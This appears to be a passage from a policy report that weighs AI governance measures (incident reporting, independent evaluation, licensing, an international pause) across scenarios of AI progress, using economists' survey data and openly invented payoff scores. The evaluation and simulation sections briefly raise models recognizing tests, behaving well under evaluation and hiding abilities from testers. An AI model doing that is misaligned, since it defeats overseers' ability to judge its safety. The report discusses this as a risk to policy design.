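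The economists' forecasts varied widely around the averages. A quarter of them gave slow progress less than a 17 percent chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60 percent. They answered before METR's November evidence of acceleration, so 14 percent for rapid progress is probably too low now.

The economists forecast how six policies would affect the American economy, first in general and then assuming rapid progress. The last two columns show the median effect on annual growth by 2030, in percentage points.

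| Policy | Economists in favor | Public in favor | Effect in general | Effect if progress is rapid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Better unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Large federal program to speed up AI | 55.8% | 44.6% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Tax on heavy use of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 | 0 |
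| Guaranteed federal job | 13.7% | 57.1% | 0 | 0 |

Karger and colleagues asked economists only once which policies they supported, without specifying how fast AI would progress, so nobody knows which they would favor if progress were rapid. Retraining is the best guess, because it was the most popular policy and the economists expected it to help more under rapid progress. They thought it would raise the share of adults working or looking for work by half a percentage point in general, and by a full percentage point if progress were rapid. But some doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI improved.

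The survey also shows that knowing the scenario would resolve less uncertainty than ministers might hope. Disagreement about what would happen at a given speed of progress accounted for about 16 percent of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about the speed itself for only 0.3 percent. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty.

For economic policy, then, research into how AI affects jobs and growth may be more useful than another forecast of AI progress. The same may not be true of catastrophes. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.3 percent by 2030 even under rapid progress, compared with 2.5 percent in general, a much smaller difference than that between Slow and Accelerate in the licensing example. Each scenario was also broad enough that two economists could have imagined quite different AI systems.

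### Four measures in four scenarios

None of the economists' six policies aims mainly to prevent an AI disaster. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) say in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* that the effectiveness of measures with that aim is still uncertain. The scores below are therefore invented. They show how many points each measure would add to or subtract from the result of waiting. The licensing row comes from the payoff table in the earlier licensing example, which was also invented.

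| Measure | Stall | Slow | Continue | Accelerate | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Incident reporting | +1 | +2 | +4 | +3 | +2.5 |
| Independent evaluation | −2 | +1 | +6 | +12 | +4.25 |
| Licensing | −50 | −35 | +5 | +60 | −5 |
| Internationally agreed pause | −60 | −45 | −15 | +75 | −11.25 |

A duty to report serious AI incidents helps most in Continue, where there are enough accidents to learn from and enough time to correct the causes. It helps less in Accelerate, because the first serious incident may itself be the disaster. The direct harm is mostly paperwork, but a bigger danger is that ministers feel protected when nobody can act on the reports. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reporting laws are based on the assumption that somebody in government can trace an incident to its cause, contain it and repair the damage. If a review finds that reports are going unused,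 the government should put any additional money into response instead of reporting.

Reporting is also quick to set up. California passed its law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York passed one in December 2025 that will apply from January 2027. Building an office that can respond to the reports will probably take longer.

Independent evaluation is most valuable when AI is advancing quickly and a company's own reports understate it, as METR found at Anthropic. If progress stalls, the evaluators have less to do. Evaluation can do harm if a model recognizes the test and behaves well, because the clean result encourages people to trust a dangerous system. Evidence that models regularly hide abilities from testers would therefore weaken the case for evaluation, as would developers refusing access to unreleased models. Governments would then have to rely more on monitoring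 AI in use, or pass laws to compel access. A government without a team like METR's would first have to recruit one and negotiate access, which could easily take a year.

Licensing can prevent a disaster in Accelerate, but only if officials can tell dangerous systems from safe ones. In slower futures it burdens useful products and favors large companies, and it could worsen the concentration of power, one of the four threats in the pilot. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, licensing beats waiting once the probability of Accelerate exceeds 31 percent. Solid evidence of acceleration could therefore justify licensing. The case for it would weaken if developers moved abroad or downloadable models caught up with the best private ones. In the earlier example, licensing took two years from the first decision to full compliance, or five months with a standby law.

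In an internationally agreed pause, the main AI powers would stop training more capable systems for a time. The pause would help most if safety research needed more time than competition allows, because no company would have to give up its lead alone. In the other scenarios, it would delay useful products and prevent little harm. If one country cheated, the most careful developers would fall behind the least careful.

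With these scores, a pause beats waiting if Accelerate is more than 35 percent likely, and beats licensing if it is more than 47 percent likely. But if secret training cut the pause's gain over waiting in Accelerate from 75 points to 20, a pause would beat waiting only if Accelerate were more than 67 percent likely. The choice therefore depends mainly on whether countries can verify that nobody is training large models in secret.

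No such agreement exists, so any estimate of its lead time is a guess, but negotiating it and setting up inspections would probably take years. Countries could shorten that time by developing verification methods now. They could also discuss in advance what would justify a pause, since disagreement about where a threshold lies, or whether anyone has crossed it, can block joint action.

### Useful everywhere but too weak

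Only incident reporting improves the result in all four scenarios. A government that rejected any measure that lowered the score in any scenario would adopt only incident reporting, and would score just 8 out of 100 in Accelerate. It would reject independent evaluation because evaluation lowers the score by two points in Stall, even though it adds four times as many points as reporting in Accelerate. If the gains can be added together, adopting both measures would raise the Accelerate score to only 20.

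A serious objection to looking for measures that are useful in every scenario is that weak measures pass this test easily because they change so little. Governments can avoid settling for weak measures by setting a minimum acceptable result for the worst scenario, then checking whether the whole package of measures reaches it.

Weak measures are more valuable when they make strong ones possible sooner. Evaluators can learn from incident reports what to test for, experienced evaluators can later staff a licensing office, and licensing records could help inspectors verify a pause. Officials should ask which stronger measure each weak one prepares for. If it prepares for none, its own small benefit has to justify adopting it.

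### When a policy changes the scenario

So far, each scenario's probability has been fixed, whatever the government did. In practice, both policies and forecasts can change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how steadily computer chips improved. Chipmakers then used it as a target, and Gordon Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. Forecasts of rapid AI progress can likewise attract money and talent that speed it up.

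Suppose Accelerate has a 40 percent chance if the government waits but only 25 percent if it adopts licensing, because licensing would slow AI, and the other scenarios split the rest equally. Wait then scores 49 and License now scores 55, so the government should license. A forecast that assumes the government will license can lead to the wrong choice, because if its 25 percent is used for both options, Wait scores 60 and licensing looks unnecessary.

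An option can score higher in every scenario and still be the wrong choice if it makes a bad scenario more likely. Suppose a subsidy for AI development adds five points in each column but raises the chance of Accelerate from 25 to 40 percent. The average score for waiting would then fall from 60 to 54. This danger is realistic, since one economist in the survey argued that the federal program to speed up AI would raise growth by making rapid progress more likely.

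The solution is to estimate the scenarios' probabilities separately for each policy option. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend asking forecasters how AI progress would change under different policies, since officials can't tell from a 20 percent chance alone whether they can affect an event. The United States needs this step, but a small country with no leading developers can usually skip it.

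### Governments and companies keep different scores

Two people can accept the same forecast and still want different policies. Sarma and colleagues mention a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security against innovation differently. In the economists' survey, respondents expected a job guarantee to raise labor force participation more than any of the other five policies would, yet they supported it least.

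In the licensing example, suppose a leading developer scores waiting in Accelerate at 70 instead of 5, because it would make large profits while other people suffered most of the harm. Licensing is then better for the company only in Continue, and only by five points. The company would not support licenses even if it knew Accelerate was coming.

A payoff table should state whose scores it contains, and officials should draw up a separate one for each group whose cooperation they need. Comparing the tables shows whether more evidence could settle a dispute. If it couldn't, the government can try to change AI developers' payoffs, for instance by making them pay for the harm their systems cause.

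### Simulating AI policy

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full computational RDM study of AI policy. Mengesha and colleagues apply the principles of RDM but use their own ratings instead of a simulation. With fewer than 30 scenarios and only two values on each axis, they can't find the conditions under which a measure begins to fail, such as having less than six months' warning.

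Several people have proposed going further, often with agent-based models, in which many simulated actors follow their own rules and respond to one another. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) describes a laboratory for testing combinations of AI regulations this way. Its simulations would track harm, innovation, and side effects such as companies exploiting gaps between countries' rules or complying only on paper. They could also show which regulations strengthen or undermine each other. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance, and values it more for revealing unintended consequences than for making predictions.

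A first study could test the four measures together in thousands of futures. It might vary how fast AI improves, how well evaluations detect dangerous abilities, how many developers move abroad, and whether countries cheat on a pause. Scenario discovery could then find combinations of these conditions under which the measures fail as a group. For example, licensing and evaluation might both fail if models learned to hide their abilities, because the licensing office would rely on the same tests.

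Modeling how developers respond to rules would be the hardest part, because there is little experience to check a model against. California's reporting law, for example, has been in force for less than a year. If several governments adapted the same model, they would share its mistakes. But even a rough model could show which unknown facts about developers most affect the choice of policy, and officials could then investigate those first.
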